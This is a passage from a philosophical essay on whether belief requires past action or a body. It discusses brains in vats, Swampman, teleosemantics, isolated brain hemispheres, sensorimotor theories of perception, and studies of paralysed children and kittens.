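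If the engineers used her commands on Monday and discarded them on Tuesday, she could not tell the difference, and it seems implausible that she lost her beliefs overnight. Someone who defines belief as readiness to act can agree that she kept them. Her commands would move the body if the engineers reconnected the cable, so her readiness is only masked.

The past-action requirement has more trouble if the engineers have discarded her commands since her brain began to work. She has never done anything, though she has always seemed to herself to be doing things, and her brain has gone through the same states as one whose commands took effect. If the requirement means that a thinker must really have acted, she has no beliefs, while the other brain has a full set. A defender could instead require that a thinker has sent commands and received results that fit them. That is more plausible, but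 it makes what happens inside the brain matter more than what the brain has done.

### Putnam on vats and trees

Hilary Putnam used the vat to ask what a thinker's words and thoughts can be about. *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) opens with an ant that crawls over sand and happens to trace a line resembling Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and hasn't drawn him. Putnam next imagines people on a planet without trees who find a sheet of paper that fell from a spaceship. If the marks are spilled paint that happens to look like a tree, the pictures these people form in their minds aren't pictures of a tree, even if they are exactly like ours. He concludes that resemblance isn't enough to make words or mental images about something.

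He then supposes that every sentient being has always been a brain in a vat. The machinery that tends them exists by sheer chance, so no programmer who had seen a tree wrote its software. When one of these brains thinks that there is a tree ahead, nothing connects the thought with real trees. At most, Putnam suggests, it is about trees in the simulation, or about whatever goes on in the computer when the brain seems to see one. The same is true of the brain's words "brain" and "vat", which gives him a surprising argument:

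1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "vat" doesn't refer to the tank that holds my brain.
2. In that case, when I say "I am a brain in a vat", I am talking about simulated vats or bits of computer activity, and what I say is false.
3. If I have not always been a brain in a vat, what I say is plainly false.
4. So it is false whenever I say it.

A common response was that if this argument worked, we could no longer be sure what our own words meant, which would be worse than being unsure about external objects such as trees. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, argues that this uncertainty doesn't follow from the view that words refer through causal connections. Chalmers objects that the argument covers too few words. It may work for "brain", which a speaker attaches to a kind of thing she has encountered. But she could define "envatted"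 as having a mind that exchanges inputs and outputs with a simulated world, and a vat brain could then correctly think that it was envatted.

Putnam denies that these brains can think about trees. He doesn't deny that they think.

### A machine that only exchanges text

Putnam judges a machine more harshly in the same chapter. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Putnam asks whether a similar test could show that a machine refers to things. His machine has no eyes, ears or limbs, and its program couldn't use them if it did. It can chat delightfully about the New England countryside but could not recognise an apple tree in front of it.

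People have habits that take them from seeing an apple to saying that they see one, and from saying that they will buy apples to going out and buying some. The machine has neither kind of habit, so Putnam regards its conversation as a play of symbols that resembles talk about apples in the way the ant's line resembles Churchill. Two of these machines could go on fooling each other forever even if the rest of the world vanished. The machine's programmers had seen apples, but Putnam thinks this connection is much too weak to make the machine's words refer to them. If every apple disappeared, the machine would talk about apples just as before.

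The machine can neither perceive apples nor act on them, so the example can't show that a thinker needs both abilities. A completely locked-in patient who can still see would notice if a nurse replaced the apple on her table with a pear, even though she couldn't do anything about it. A Weather Watcher is in the same position. Putnam's complaint that the machine is insensitive to apples doesn't apply to either of them, and I can find nothing in the example that counts against a thinker which perceives but never acts.

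### Recently moved and always there

Putnam's argument covers only brains that have always been in a vat. If a scientist moved the tea drinker's brain into a vat last night, her thoughts are still about ordinary kettles, because she spent years among them. Chalmers imagines being connected yesterday to a simulation in which he flew to Las Vegas. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because he means the real city and his body is in a laboratory in Tucson. His older beliefs, such as that he was born in Sydney, are still true.

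If the philosopher Tyler Burge is right, a past can supply a thinker with content for a while, but her present surroundings gradually replace it as the source. In 1988 Burge discussed people who move, without knowing it, to a place where a different substance fills the rivers and taps. At first their word "water" still refers to what they drank at home, but eventually, though nobody can say how long it takes, it comes to refer to the local substance.

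Chalmers argues that a brain that has always been in a vat has mostly true beliefs. If we found out that we had always been in a simulation ourselves, he thinks, we would have learned that physical processes consist of computation, that our minds lie outside physical space but interact with it, and that someone made the physical world. Any of these discoveries would be startling, but none would show that tables don't exist, just as physicists didn't show this when they discovered that tables are mostly empty space. He concludes that if the vat brain thinks it is out in the sun, it is right. The person can be in the sun while the brain is in a dark laboratory, just as someone with an immaterial soul could be in the sun although the soul was not.

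Chalmers still defends this view in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, at least for perfect simulations. Hanley (2016) uses the meaning of words for kinds of things to argue that the view doesn't solve the problem of scepticism, though it may be attractive in other ways. They disagree about whether the brain's beliefs are true, but it would have beliefs either way, since a brain that was wrong about every kettle it had ever seen would still believe that there were kettles.

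Chalmers also considers a person whom a scientist has just created, complete with memories, and connected to a new simulation. He thinks most of this person's beliefs about the present would be true and many of their beliefs about the past would be false. He assumes that a being with no past can have beliefs, which several philosophers deny.

### Swampman

The best-known case of a being without a past comes from Donald Davidson's essay *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

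Davidson thought that there was a difference between him and Swampman, his imagined copy. Swampman can't recognise a friend, because he has never met any. He says "house", but he didn't learn the word from houses or from people talking about them, so he can't mean by it what Davidson meant. Davidson didn't see how his copy could mean anything by the sounds he made, or have any thoughts.

Swampman has no past, but unlike a locked-in patient, he can do anything Davidson could and is as ready to act as anyone. Stalnaker defines beliefs and desires only by what a being is disposed to do, so on his definition Swampman has a full set of both. If Davidson is right that Swampman has no thoughts, readiness to act isn't enough for belief.

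Swampman has never acted, but he has also never seen a house, heard a word or learned anything, so his case doesn't show that thought requires having acted in the past. Someone could agree with Davidson that Swampman has no thoughts and still hold that a lifetime of watching, without a single movement, would have been enough for thought. To find out whether acting matters, we need a theory of what the past contributes.

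### Learning to pull back

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske described how an inner state can become a belief through learning. Suppose a small girl has an inner state that occurs when the ring on the stove in front of her is hot. At first the state has no particular effect on her hands. After she touches the ring and burns herself, the state makes her pull back. Through learning, it has come to cause that movement because it indicates heat. According to Dretske, the state now has the function of indicating heat and has become a belief.

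In general terms, learning makes an inner state C a cause of some movement M because C indicates a condition F, and C thereby acquires the function of indicating F. This explains how a belief can be false. If the setting sun makes a cold ring glow, C may still occur, and it then fails to perform its function. The belief's content also helps explain what the girl does. The glow triggers today's movement, but she pulls back rather than reaching out because C accompanied heat in the past.

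Dretske thought that learning could make an internal state a belief, but that evolution couldn't. Some moths dive when they hear a bat, because moths that did so survived and left offspring with the same wiring. That wiring is explained by what such states indicated in earlier moths and not by anything this moth has learned, so Dretske didn't count the moth's state as a belief. His version of the past-action requirement is therefore the most personal, since it requires believers to have learned to move by moving.

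### Functions from ancestors

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau count the past of a thinker's ancestors as well as the thinker's own. They are the best-known defenders of teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on the function it acquired through a history of selection or learning. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive by pumping it. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has this function, which is why we call it diseased.

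Millikan determines a signal's content by looking at its users. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors only when danger was near, so the slap means danger, even when only a branch has frightened the beaver. For beliefs, the users are the parts of the mind that draw conclusions and guide action. Papineau's version is closer to Stalnaker's. On his account, desires have the function of bringing about certain results, and a belief is true in the conditions in which the actions it prompts would achieve the desired results.

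Few human beliefs are old enough for evolution to have favoured them individually. No ancestor of Tavalaro's, for example, believed that Judy had come to the hospital. Millikan addresses this problem by comparing beliefs to a chameleon's skin patterns. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before, on a background that none has sat on. The pattern still has the function of matching that background, because the mechanism that produces it has the function of matching the skin to backgrounds. Similarly, a brain whose mechanisms have the function of keeping track of people can produce a new belief about a new person.

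### Four thinkers and their histories

On all these accounts, a woman who becomes paralysed at 31 can still have beliefs. Her inner states acquired their functions while she could move, and they keep those functions, as the diseased heart does. Dretske's account becomes strained only when she learns something entirely new. Suppose she learns to recognise the squeak of one nurse's shoes. The inner state she uses to recognise it has never controlled a movement and never will. A follower of Dretske could reply that she builds the belief from ideas of shoes, people and sounds that she acquired when she could act. This reply is reasonable for most of what a paralysed adult learns, but she had no earlier idea of this particular squeak.

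The accounts disagree about a person paralysed from birth. If she has never moved anything, none of her internal states has learned to control a movement, so on Dretske's account she believes nothing. If she can move her eyes, she may have learned to look towards a voice, and could then have some beliefs. On Millikan's and Papineau's accounts, it doesn't matter that she has never acted, because she inherited her belief-forming mechanisms from people who acted on their beliefs. Their answer is much easier to accept, but it means that her beliefs may depend on a history she took no part in.

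One could rescue Dretske's account by allowing learning to give an inner state control over something other than movement. A girl who couldn't move might learn to expect her mother's face when she heard a certain step, and to turn her attention to the door. Her inner state would then have a function it acquired through experience. But this change abandons the account's connection with outward action, and it would also allow for thinkers that by nature never move.

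Natural selection favours a trait only if it makes some difference to survival or reproduction. If a Weather Watcher's expectation of frost made it thicken its sap, selection could have favoured the expectation, though thickening sap might itself count as behaviour. If its thoughts make no difference to its body at all, evolution can't have given them a function, and they are at best a by-product of something else. They can't have inherited a function from its ancestors' actions either, because its ancestors never acted.

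A Weather Watcher can still learn. It expects a dry afternoon, gets rain, and expects rain the next time it sees such clouds. Some of its inner states persist because they predicted the weather correctly, and others disappear because they didn't. If this kind of learning can give a state a function, the Weather Watcher has the kind of past that teleosemantics generally requires, even though it has never acted. Only the versions that explain content by its use in guiding action would also require past action. Their defenders can say that prediction matters only because it eventually helps someone act. That is true of animals, but it seems to assume what the Weather Watchers were meant to test.

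An exact duplicate made this morning has no history, so on all these accounts it starts with no beliefs. It may soon gain some. By evening it will have learned from experiences such as burning its fingers and finding the kitchen, and Dretske's conditions will begin to apply. The duplicate would not notice the change, because as far as it could tell, it had held these beliefs all along.

### Whether Swampman refutes these accounts

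Many philosophers take this as a refutation. If Swampman sees a bus coming and runs for it, the obvious explanation is that he thinks he can catch it. Anyone who predicts his actions from Davidson's beliefs will be right every time. It seems perverse to say that the same explanation is true of Davidson but false of a man with the same brain running for the same bus.

People also seem to know that they have beliefs without knowing anything about their ancestry. Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world could have begun five minutes ago, with everyone already remembering a past that never happened. If it did, it seems that we have had many false beliefs about history, but these accounts imply that nobody had any beliefs when the world began.

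Millikan had accepted the consequence before Davidson published his example. In 1984 she imagined molecules coming together by chance to form someone's exact double, and held that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears. Dretske later compared the case with a car whose fuel gauge is broken, so that its needle doesn't move. If lightning in a scrapyard produced an exact copy of the car, the copy's needle wouldn't move either, but that part wouldn't be broken, because nobody had made it to measure fuel. If history can determine whether a gauge is broken, it might also determine whether a brain state is a belief.

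The comparison is less convincing for Swampman than for the car. We can predict what the needle will do without using the word "broken", but if we stop saying that Swampman believes the bus is coming, we need another word for whatever makes him run.

Papineau defends teleosemantics differently, by presenting it as a discovery about what beliefs are, like the discovery that water contains hydrogen, so the fact that we can imagine a believer without a history doesn't count against it. Swampman is imaginary, and every believer anyone has met has a history. Someone who denies evolution can still accept that people think, just as someone who knows no chemistry can accept that there is water in the sea.

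This protects the theory from the charge that it gets the meaning of "belief" wrong, but it doesn't show that the theory is correct. Chemists found hydrogen in the water they examined and could explain water's behaviour by its composition. Nobody has examined a range of thinkers and found that their histories, rather than the present organisation of their brains, explain what they do. Every thinker studied so far has had both a history and an organised brain, so the evidence fits either view. Chalmers's remark about "schminking" also applies here. Even if Swampman has only something like beliefs, he uses them to catch buses and answer letters, and it isn't clear what he is missing.

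Whether belief depends on history makes little difference for paralysed people. If it does, they have the history of their species and usually their own, and if it doesn't, their present thoughts are enough. The question matters a great deal for beings with neither bodies nor ancestors, because a defender of teleosemantics must find some other process that gave their states functions.

### Cortex cut off inside the skull

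Nobody has kept a human brain alive in a vat, but surgeons treat severe epilepsy in some children by disconnecting the diseased half of the cortex from the rest of the brain and leaving it in place with its blood supply. This operation is called a hemispherotomy. The child lives with the other half, which is plainly conscious. The isolated half receives no input from the senses, except through the smell pathway in some patients, and cannot control the body.

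Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), ask whether such tissue could have experiences. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that isn't shaped by sensory input and can't be expressed in movement. Locked-in patients are not islands, because they can still see and hear. People with severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the nerves outside the brain stop working, come closer. Some become completely paralysed and lose much of their sensation. A few have recalled being vividly conscious at the time, though they could report this only after they recovered.

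Bayne and colleagues discuss two other candidates, brains removed from the skull and cerebral organoids. In a study by Vrselja and colleagues, researchers removed pig brains up to four hours after death and supplied them with a solution carrying oxygen and nutrients. Cells worked for several hours and some connections between them were active, but there was no sign of organised activity across the brain. The solution contained a drug that suppresses nerve activity, so the experiment couldn't show what the brains might have done without it. Cerebral organoids are small structures grown from stem cells that develop some features of a human brain. Some produce electrical waves a little like those of premature babies. Unlike a child's isolated hemisphere, an organoid has never been part of someone who perceived or acted.

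Brain scans of isolated hemispheres at first looked promising. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, studied two children and found organised networks in the disconnected half, whose activity a computer program classed with that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, scanned 26 people after the operation and 24 healthy volunteers, looking for the default-mode network, a group of areas that become more active when people daydream or remember. In the eight patients whose isolated half was intact enough to examine, activity in the network's main areas still rose and fell together, but the usual opposition between this network and other regions was weaker than in the volunteers.

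Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Even calling it necessary may be too strong, because the same networks can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences. They can also persist in coma and under general anaesthesia. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) report both findings in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, and used EEG instead.

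They studied ten children. Surgery had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and the back part of a hemisphere in the other three. They compared recordings from the year before surgery with recordings from about seven months to three years after it, all made while the children were awake. Their main measure was how steeply the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls from slow rhythms to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. After surgery it became steeper in the isolated cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly on the other side.

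Colombo and colleagues then compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children, awake and asleep. The connected half of the patients' brains looked awake, while the isolated half looked like a brain in deep sleep, even when the child was awake. But the isolated half's slow waves were smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep, and it lacked the short bursts of faster activity called spindles. Colombo and colleagues conclude, provisionally, that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness.

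Slow waves don't guarantee that consciousness is absent. People woken from the deepest stage of sleep report no experience about 70 per cent of the time, but the rest of the time they report some. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Bayne and colleagues proposed to look for islands of awareness with measures of the complexity of brain activity. *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, from GIGA-Consciousness at the University of Liège, discusses this proposal. Researchers would still have to decide how much complexity was enough, and they couldn't check their decision against an isolated hemisphere's reports, because it can't make any.

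We can also learn little from the result about whether thought needs action, because the surgeons cut the fibres from the thalamus and brain stem that keep the cortex awake, as well as those to the muscles and from the senses. Colombo and colleagues attribute the slow waves to the loss of this input from the thalamus and brain stem. A brain in a vat would keep its brain stem, as Tavalaro kept the part of hers that mattered for staying awake. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing input, and perhaps restore some form of consciousness.

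Even an awake hemisphere would not necessarily believe anything. It might hold traces of what the child learned before the operation. A sleeping person also keeps her beliefs, but unlike the hemisphere, she can wake up and use them. For patients in whom the pathway for smell survives, Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether the isolated cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours. If it did, it would be the closest real case to a Weather Watcher, because it could distinguish smells but not act on them.

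## Whether thought needs a body that has moved

The isolated hemispheres do not settle whether thought needs movement. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that it does, because bodily activity is part of perceiving and thinking. Moro and colleagues (2022) describe a range of theories. At one extreme, the mind works on symbols, and the systems for movement merely carry out its decisions. At the other, thinking emerges from the continual interaction of brain, body and surroundings, and needs no symbols. A locked-in patient who thinks clearly is expected on the first theory but needs explaining on the second, where someone paralysed from birth who thinks clearly needs explaining even more.

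### Seeing as a skill

The philosopher Alva Noë has made one of the strongest cases for the role of bodily activity in perception. His model in *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006) is a blind person who finds her way around a room by tapping with a cane. She discovers the room's layout gradually by moving, and each tap is informative because she knows how she moved the cane.

Noë thinks sight works the same way. When a woman walks towards a door, it fills more of her view, and when she turns her eyes to the left, the scene shifts to the right. She has mastered these rules, even if she has never put them into words. Noë calls this mastery sensorimotor knowledge, and claims that it is part of seeing itself as well as something that helps people learn to see. Keefer (2009), in *Defending Noë's Enactive Theory of Perception*, explains the claim with Noë's example of a tomato. The viewer sees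 a whole round object, although only its front faces her. According to Noë, she can do this because she understands how moving around the tomato would bring more of it into view.

If Noë is right, a creature that had never moved might have sensations of white and grey without seeing any clouds, and so would have little basis for believing that rain was coming. Noë doesn't extend this to every kind of thought, since he allows that blind creatures may be able to think. But he denies that the capacities for perception, action and thought are separable, even in principle.

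His main evidence is what he calls experiential blindness, in which people have visual sensations but can't see properly because they can't connect the sensations with movement and thought. A man known as S.B. gained sight through surgery after a lifetime of blindness. When the bandages came off, he heard the surgeon's voice, turned towards it and saw a blur. He concluded that it must be a face because he knew voices came from faces. Another example is a volunteer, K, who wore glasses with prisms that bent the light entering his eyes. Walls looked slanted, and a truck seemed to bend as he followed it with his eyes. His eyes were healthy and the light reaching them was sharp, but moving his head no longer changed what he saw in the way he was used to. People who wear such glasses and actively explore their surroundings eventually see normally again, and taking the glasses off then causes the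 same confusion.

Noë concedes that years without sight may stunt the visual parts of the brain, so S.B. may have had abnormal sensations as well as too little knowledge of how they depended on movement. The glasses are better evidence than the surgical cases because K had nothing wrong with his eyes or brain. But K still recognised trucks, walls and trees, and had beliefs about them, some of which were false. His confusion shows that movement contributes to an orderly view of space, but not that a person without that order would have no beliefs about what was in front of her.

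The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa also objects that a skill can help cause perception without being part of it, just as a cook's training helps produce a soup without being an ingredient. Aizawa (2006), in *Understanding the embodiment of perception*, grants that perception is embodied in an obvious sense, because a creature needs sense organs to turn light and sound into signals its nervous system can use, but Noë's claim goes much further. Gangopadhyay (2010), in *Experiential blindness revisited*, accepts that the objections reveal limits in Noë's theory, but thinks they do little to threaten the general idea that perception and action depend on each other.

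### Paralysed people who still see

Noë denies that his theory implies that paralysed people are blind. He says that quadriplegics can move their eyes and heads and get around in wheelchairs. More importantly, they still understand how movements would change what they see, even movements they can no longer make. He thinks that paralysis of the eyes themselves would cause blindness, though, because healthy eyes make tiny jumps several times a second and an image held still on the retina fades.

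Aizawa (2010), in *Consciousness*, argues that quadriplegia is the wrong test. He cites experiments, including Scott Smith's, in which a drug completely paralyzed awake volunteers, and reports from surgical patients who woke during an operation and couldn't move. These people still had experiences. Aizawa also asks how Noë can account for locked-in patients. If seeing is an activity of exploring the world, it is puzzling that someone completely inactive can be conscious.

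The fading of still images supports Noë's view less than it seems to. An image fades because it stays in the same place on the retina, and it can reappear if experimenters move it while the eye stays still. Sight therefore needs the light reaching the retina to change, but a nurse walking past can change it just as the patient's own eye movements can. Voices change even if the listener doesn't move. A completely locked-in patient might see badly but still hear her sister come in, recognise her voice and believe that her sister has brought the children.

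Keefer describes a dilemma Aizawa poses for Noë. Noë could say that paralysed people perceive because they can still move a little, but people under complete muscular blockade can't move at all and still perceive. Or he could say that they perceive because they know how movement would change their sensations. Aizawa thinks this would turn a bodily skill into theoretical knowledge, and that the body would then matter much less than Noë claimed.

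Sensorimotor theorists mostly hold that perception requires knowledge of the effects of movement rather than movement itself. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan, who developed the theory with Noë, compares a perceiver to an explorer, who is still an explorer while he spends the night in his tent. In 2007 Noë wrote that neither he nor O'Regan considers action necessary for experience, and that experience depends on implicit knowledge of the effects of movement. Aizawa quotes both remarks. He finds passages in Noë's work that seem to require movement, but grants that Noë argues most fully for the version that requires only knowledge.

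Keefer denies that this knowledge has to be theoretical. He notes that Noë likens it to knowing how to dance, and a dancer who breaks both legs still knows how to dance without having memorised instructions. In Keefer's view, a person needs only to have been able to move around at some time. If he became paralysed today, his past experience of moving would still allow him to see whole tomatoes. Someone who had used a wheelchair all her life could also acquire the knowledge, because she would have seen how things look different as she moved past them.

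This is a past-action requirement, applied to perception, and people paralysed as adults easily meet it. But the know-how now seems to be stored in the brain, so an exact duplicate of the dancer would have it too, without ever having danced. Keefer anticipates part of this objection. He imagines neuroscientists finding a region of cortex that does what Noë says sensorimotor knowledge does, and replies that the region could have developed only because the person had moved around in the world. That may be true of people, but it is a claim about how they acquire the knowledge, and it would be false if some of them turned out to have acquired it another way.

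### Agency that outlasts movement

Kyselo and Di Paolo (2015), in *Locked-in syndrome: a challenge for embodied cognitive science*, argue that the case of locked-in patients requires anyone who thinks the body is crucial for thought to explain what they mean by "body". They examine the sensorimotor approach, enactivism, and the extended approach, which holds that tools such as notebooks can be part of a person's mind.

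They argue that the first two approaches either fail to explain in bodily terms how locked-in patients think or explain it by giving the body only a past role. If the body contributes to thinking only by moving, the theory doesn't explain how a patient who lies still can wonder whether her sister will visit. If past movement is enough, the theory can explain her thinking, but her body's part in it ended with her stroke. The theorist, who began by denying that thinking happens only in the brain, now seems to accept that it does in this patient.

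Treating a brain-computer interface as an extension of her mind doesn't solve the problem either. The man with ALS had already decided what to ask for when he chose letters with a tone, and the equipment replaced the nerves and muscles that had once carried out his choices. *Locked-in Syndrome and BCI* (Kyselo, 2011) also rejects the extended account of how these devices affect patients, and suggests understanding the self as a form of human autonomy.

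Enactivists start from biology. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own membrane and the other parts that keep it alive, and if it stops, it falls apart. Some things are therefore good for it and others are bad. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar counts as food only because the bacterium needs it. Enactivists call this "sense-making" and regard human thinking as a much more elaborate form of it. Netland (2022) similarly argues in *The lived, living, and behavioral sense of perception* that the sensorimotor theory doesn't do justice to the meaning that things have for a perceiver, and that we should think of the perceiver as a living body.

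A locked-in patient's body is still alive, so this account applies to her now. She gets cold, tired and thirsty, which is partly why the open window matters to her. Kyselo and Di Paolo conclude that embodiment consists in forms of agency that paralysis doesn't remove, and that enactivism is therefore the approach to embodiment best able to explain these patients.

Their proposal keeps the idea that thinking needs a body but gives up the idea that it needs movement. If the Weather Watchers are plants, as in Arpaly and Schroeder's version, they repair themselves, need light and water, and can do well or badly. An enactivist who doesn't require movement therefore has no obvious reason to deny that they could think. She could insist that real agency includes some control over one's surroundings, but then a patient in the completely locked-in state would again be a problem for her. She would also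 have to deny that Chalmers's arithmetician thinks, since it has no needs and does nothing to keep itself in existence. Her view requires a thinker to be alive, but it may not require the thinker ever to have moved.

Paralysed patients can't help decide whether thinking requires life, because they are all alive. They also all have working human brains, so someone who thinks the brain is enough would also expect them to think. Self-maintenance alone can't be enough for belief, since few people would say that a bacterium believes there is sugar ahead. An enactivist has to add something, perhaps memory, expectation or the ability to draw conclusions. Functionalists use the same things to explain belief, and once a theory includes them, it is less clear what requiring life adds.

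### Whether imagining tennis is an action

The patients who carried out instructions in thought seem to be good examples of agency without movement. The woman who imagined tennis in the scanner, for instance, seems to have done so on purpose. According to Aizawa, Anthony Morse has suggested that imagination can be a form of action, which would allow Noë to require action without requiring muscles.

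Philosophers disagree about how much of thinking is something people do. Alfred Mele discusses the task of thinking of seven animals whose names begin with "g". A person can deliberately work at this until she has seven, but she can't decide in advance to think of a goat, because she would already have thought of one. Galen Strawson's 2003 paper *Mental Ballistics* argues that people can do little more than turn their minds to a problem and bring them back when they wander, and that the thoughts that follow just come to them.

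The woman in the scanner acted even by Strawson's strict standard, since she turned her mind to tennis and kept it there. The patient who answered questions about his father chose to imagine tennis to mean "yes", and he had to keep the question in mind while he did so. But he didn't choose to believe that his father was called Alexander, and remembering the name may have taken no effort. Imagining tennis expressed his belief as a nod would have and, like a nod, was distinct from the belief.

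Imagining tennis isn't the kind of action that Noë's original thesis requires. When a woman turns her head, what she sees changes, which is how she can learn what her movements do. When she imagines a serve, the inside of the scanner looks the same. She may be using what she learned from playing or watching tennis, so the result is compatible with the view that paralysed people retain their know-how, but it doesn't show that they could have acquired it without moving.

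One could broaden the thesis to count any deliberate mental activity as action. The patient would then satisfy it, but so would a Weather Watcher doing sums and Chalmers's arithmetician. The broader thesis would exclude hardly any imagined thinkers, because most of them do at least some of their thinking deliberately. It still couldn't explain what believing consists in, because people keep their beliefs in dreamless sleep, when they aren't doing anything with their minds.

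### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

Psychologists can test whether animals need to move to acquire the know-how that Noë describes. He cites an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from short daily sessions on a carousel inside a striped cylinder. One kitten in each pair walked in a harness and pulled the other around in a small hanging box, so both saw much the same thing.

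Held and Hein then tested how the kittens used their eyes. They lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would stretch out its paws, and moved an object quickly towards its face to see whether it would blink. They also put it on a platform with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep one on the other, though glass made both sides safe. The kittens that had walked reached out, blinked and chose the shallow side, but those that had ridden didn't reliably do any of these things. Noë explains the difference by saying that an animal must move itself to learn how sensations depend on movement.

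Between sessions, the kittens that rode could move around in dark cages with their mothers and littermates. They had therefore both moved and seen, but had rarely been able to see the effects of their own walking. The experiment tests whether kittens need to experience movement and sight together, and it provides very little evidence about an animal that has never moved.

Every test also required a bodily response. A kitten that didn't stretch out its paws may not have seen that the table was close, as Noë supposes, or it may have seen this without having learned what to do with its paws. The results fit both explanations. After two days of moving freely in a lighted room, the kittens that had ridden performed normally, so they quickly made up for anything they had lacked. The experiment is good evidence that moving itself helps a young animal use its sight, but it is weak evidence that an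 animal without such movement would perceive nothing, and even weaker evidence that it would believe nothing.

### Understanding speech without speaking

Researchers can study children who have never been able to make a particular kind of movement and ask whether they lack the thoughts that supposedly depend on it. In 1962, the linguist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy with congenital anarthria, an inability from birth to produce the sounds of speech. The boy carried out complicated instructions and answered Lenneberg's questions by nodding or shaking his head. He had learned the grammar of English without ever speaking it.

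Stromswold and Lichtenstein, in *The Relationship between Phoneme Production and Perception in Speech-Impaired and Typically-Developing Children*, review this case and add another, a child with developmental apraxia (difficulty planning the movements of speech) who hardly spoke but had no trouble understanding other people. In their first study, they tested how well this child could identify phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. In their second, they compared how well 28 typically developing children could identify phonemes with how well they could pronounce them. They regard both sets of results as support for Lenneberg. Fourcin's *Language development in the absence of expressive speech* (1975) also uses cases of congenital anarthria to argue that understanding language is more basic than producing it.

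These cases test John B. Watson's theory better than Smith's hour under curare does. Smith had been talking for decades before his experiment, so one could argue that his silent thoughts relied on movements he had learned in speaking. Lenneberg's boy had never talked, but he could understand a question, work out the answer and believe that it was right.

He could still use the rest of his body, and Lenneberg relied on this to find out what he understood. The case therefore shows that a person can understand language without ever having spoken, but it leaves open whether he could have done so without having walked to the table, picked up toys and looked where his mother pointed. In 1967 Lenneberg wrote that a child's capacity for language may develop even if something blocks the child's responses, and that signs of understanding would then be the only evidence of it. But a child whose every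 response was blocked couldn't show those signs.

### Space without crawling

The view that knowledge depends on movement seems more promising for knowledge of space. Babies' ability to find hidden objects tends to improve around when they learn to move around. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews evidence that moving around is correlated with spatial abilities and may also be important for learning spatial words. But babies change in many other ways at the same age, so crawling may not cause the improvement.

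Children with spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) provide a way to separate these possibilities. Ngawa and colleagues explain in *Longitudinal developmental profile of newborns and toddlers treated for spinal muscular atrophy* that SMA is a genetic disease in which the body makes too little of a certain protein and the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control the muscles degenerate. Children with type 2 are very weak and, without treatment, never walk.

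In a 2002 study of spatial thinking, the French psychologists James Rivière and Roger Lécuyer compared twelve children of about two who had type 2 spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) with twelve healthy children on tasks that involved searching for a hidden object. The children with SMA succeeded, although they had never crawled or walked. They could still reach for the place where they thought the object was.

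Rivière and Lécuyer followed this with a harder task, reported in 2003 in *The C-not-B error*. They tested fourteen 29-month-old children with type 2 SMA and fourteen healthy children. The experimenter moved an object out of sight among three hiding places, and the children had to find it. The children with SMA searched in the right place, but the healthy children tended strongly to choose the last place the experimenter had visited.

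In a second experiment, the healthy children did much better when they had to wait longer before searching for the toy. They had apparently known enough to find it but had reached too soon. Rivière and Lécuyer suggest that the children with SMA were better at holding back an impulsive response, so their success doesn't show that not walking had improved their understanding of space. Even so, to search correctly, the children with SMA had to have a belief about where the toy was after it had moved out of sight, and they formed this belief without ever having crawled after things.

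Their language developed well too. Rivière's group later tested twelve children with type 2 SMA and twelve healthy children, with an average age of 33 months, on understanding and using French words for spatial relations. The children with SMA did better in one respect and equally well in the others. Joachim Sieratzki and Bencie Woll reported in 2002 that language development was advanced in young children with SMA. This may be because a toddler who can't fetch a toy has a strong reason to learn to ask for it. Speaking also involves movement, so these children had at least one effective way of acting.

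According to *SMA may affect some cognitive abilities in type 2 and 3 children*, from SMA News Today, the symptoms of type 2 begin between 6 and 18 months. Before that, these children had kicked, grasped and rolled around much like other babies. They could still move their eyes, turn their heads and use their hands, and adults carried them around. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière urge caution in interpreting the children's success. Moving around may normally help children understand space, and those who can't may compensate by looking more carefully or listening to adults. The studies show that a child can learn about space without crawling or walking, but she may still need some other kind of movement.

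Type 1 SMA comes closer to paralysis from birth. Symptoms begin in the first six months, and untreated children never learn to sit. Those who survive on a ventilator may be able to move little more than their eyes and small parts of their faces and hands. Researchers have less evidence about how these children think, partly because ordinary tests require speaking or handling objects.

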